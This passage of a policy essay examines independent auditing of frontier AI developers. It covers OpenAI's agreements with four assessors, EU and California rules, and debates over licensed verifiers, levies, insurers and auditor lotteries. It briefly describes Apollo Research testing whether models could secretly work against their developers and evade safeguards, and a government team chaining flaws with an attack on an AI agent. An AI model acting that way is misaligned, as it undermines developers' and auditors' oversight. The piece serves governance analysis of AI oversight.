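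The two accounts may describe the same conduct. An employee can answer an evaluator's question in good faith and still disclose something the policy protects. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need the messages, the policy in force at the time and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar disclosures. The damage to future audits is easier to see. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. If he is right, even an auditor with permission to interview anyone would find people unwilling to talk.

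### The November agreements

The terms of the four agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16 differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
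| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Samples of the model at different stages, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None in OpenAI's published list of access | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Approved researchers | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
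| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by studying models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its researchers work alongside OpenAI's | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Apollo's publication terms are a clear improvement on those of the summer pilot, because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit, since its main readers are the people whose models Goodfire studies. The work may well make those models safer, but the public should not count it as independent verification.

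METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to examine the company's internal incidents. According to Mother Jones, METR had argued in October that experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

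Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four agreements gives anyone access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the original pledge an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could therefore find no problems in any of the four areas without learning who overruled whom before a launch. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest to covering this, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how test results inform decisions to release models. An auditor of the March launch would most want to know the same thing.

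### What the rules require

According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU code of practice requires developers that sign it to obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. The exception is sensible while assessors are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to search hard. Anthropic's rule for its external reviewers is more specific about personal ties, covering the reviewers' relatives and housemates as well as their finances.

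In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, and OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, according to CNBC. Auditors would examine these same companies, so it is worth asking who will choose and pay each verifier, although the companies' support doesn't show that the laws are weak. The registry would do more to protect auditors' independence if each entry listed the auditor's main clients, shareholdings and recent employers.

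Verification organisations are also central to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Fathom, the policy nonprofit that has promoted the idea of such organisations since June 2025, helped draft the bill.

### The dispute over a market for verifiers

Under Fathom's plan, the government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private verifiers to check whether developers achieve them. Developers that chose to take part would gain partial protection from some kinds of legal liability. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests and could lose their licences if they failed to uphold the standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight evaluators would come to depend on AI developers for income and approve whatever they saw. He also hopes that separate verifiers would keep technical findings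 out of political disputes.

Scholl makes the best-developed objection in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. Government certification did not keep the agencies strict, because a strict agency lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties only years later. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the legal minimum and compete on speed and price.

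He adds that AI customers may not demand strictness either. Someone buying a building wants it to survive a fire, but a company buying an AI model won't bear most of the harm if a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon. Penalties on auditors can also be small. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000. Suppose a verifier could earn $1 million a year for ten years by being lenient, with a one-in-five chance of a similar fine at the end. It would expect to gain $10 million and lose

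$745,000 × 0.2 = $149,000.

Losing its licence would hurt a verifier much more than a fine, so the dispute is mostly about whether the government would notice a lenient verifier in time and act. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect audits and revoke accreditation. If that body repeated a sample of each verifier's tests every year, a lenient verifier could lose its business long before any disaster. But repeating tests can't settle every safety judgement, and a government might hesitate to close one of only three firms that can do the work. Similarly, Scholl points out that governments have spared large accounting firms for fear of leaving too little competition.

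Freedman's hope of keeping facts out of politics is harder to defend. Scholl points out that good evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of political fights. A licence might make a verifier's findings more credible, but politicians could threaten to take it away.

### Who else could pay or choose

Developers could pay auditors through a common fund, so that an auditor would not lose her income by offending one company. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. An auditor might still lose her income if she offended all the developers, for instance by recommending a more expensive test for every new model. The Forum may also see a smaller role for outsiders than an auditor would. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes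 how member firms use them "where appropriate".

A compulsory levy on developers, spent by an independent board, would remove their power to threaten an auditor's funding. The levy could be small, since a $5 million audit would take only 0.025% of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion a year. Lawmakers would still have to pass the levy and keep developers from choosing the board.

Insurers could pay for the audits instead. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural clients for auditors because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But this incentive extends only to losses the insurer has to cover. If a policy paid out at most $500 million and an accident did $50 billion of damage, the insurer would bear only 1% of the harm. It would have good reason to pay for an audit of ordinary failures, but less reason to care about the worst ones.

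Even if a fund pays the auditor, someone still has to choose the auditor. A regulator could assign auditors at random, as in the Gujarat trial. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that Fathom's plan expects to improve the tests. But the regulator could weight the lottery, giving 50 of 100 tickets to the firm whose past findings held up best, 30 to the next and 20 to the third. Firms would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developers.

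The lottery might have few eligible firms for AI audits. Of eight licensed firms, three might have no biologists and another three might employ people who had recently left the developer. A draw between the remaining two would offer little protection, particularly if the developer could guess which firm would be chosen. The regulator would also have to judge which firms' past findings had proved correct, and some of those findings may concern risks that nobody can measure.

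Government auditors need no fee from the developer, and some have the necessary skills. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the centre's experts found two new flaws. At first they thought the product blocked attacks through these flaws, but they then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself and built a method that succeeded about half the time.

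But the centre worked with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement, so it depended on the company for early access, much as a private evaluator would. A law could give government auditors the right to enter and see the records. They would still work for politicians, who may want a national industry to grow quickly. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", CNBC reports, and has signalled that he will let the companies police themselves. A government auditor under such a president might own no shares, charge no fee and choose her own interviewees, but still have reason to fear for her job if she recommended delaying a launch by three weeks.
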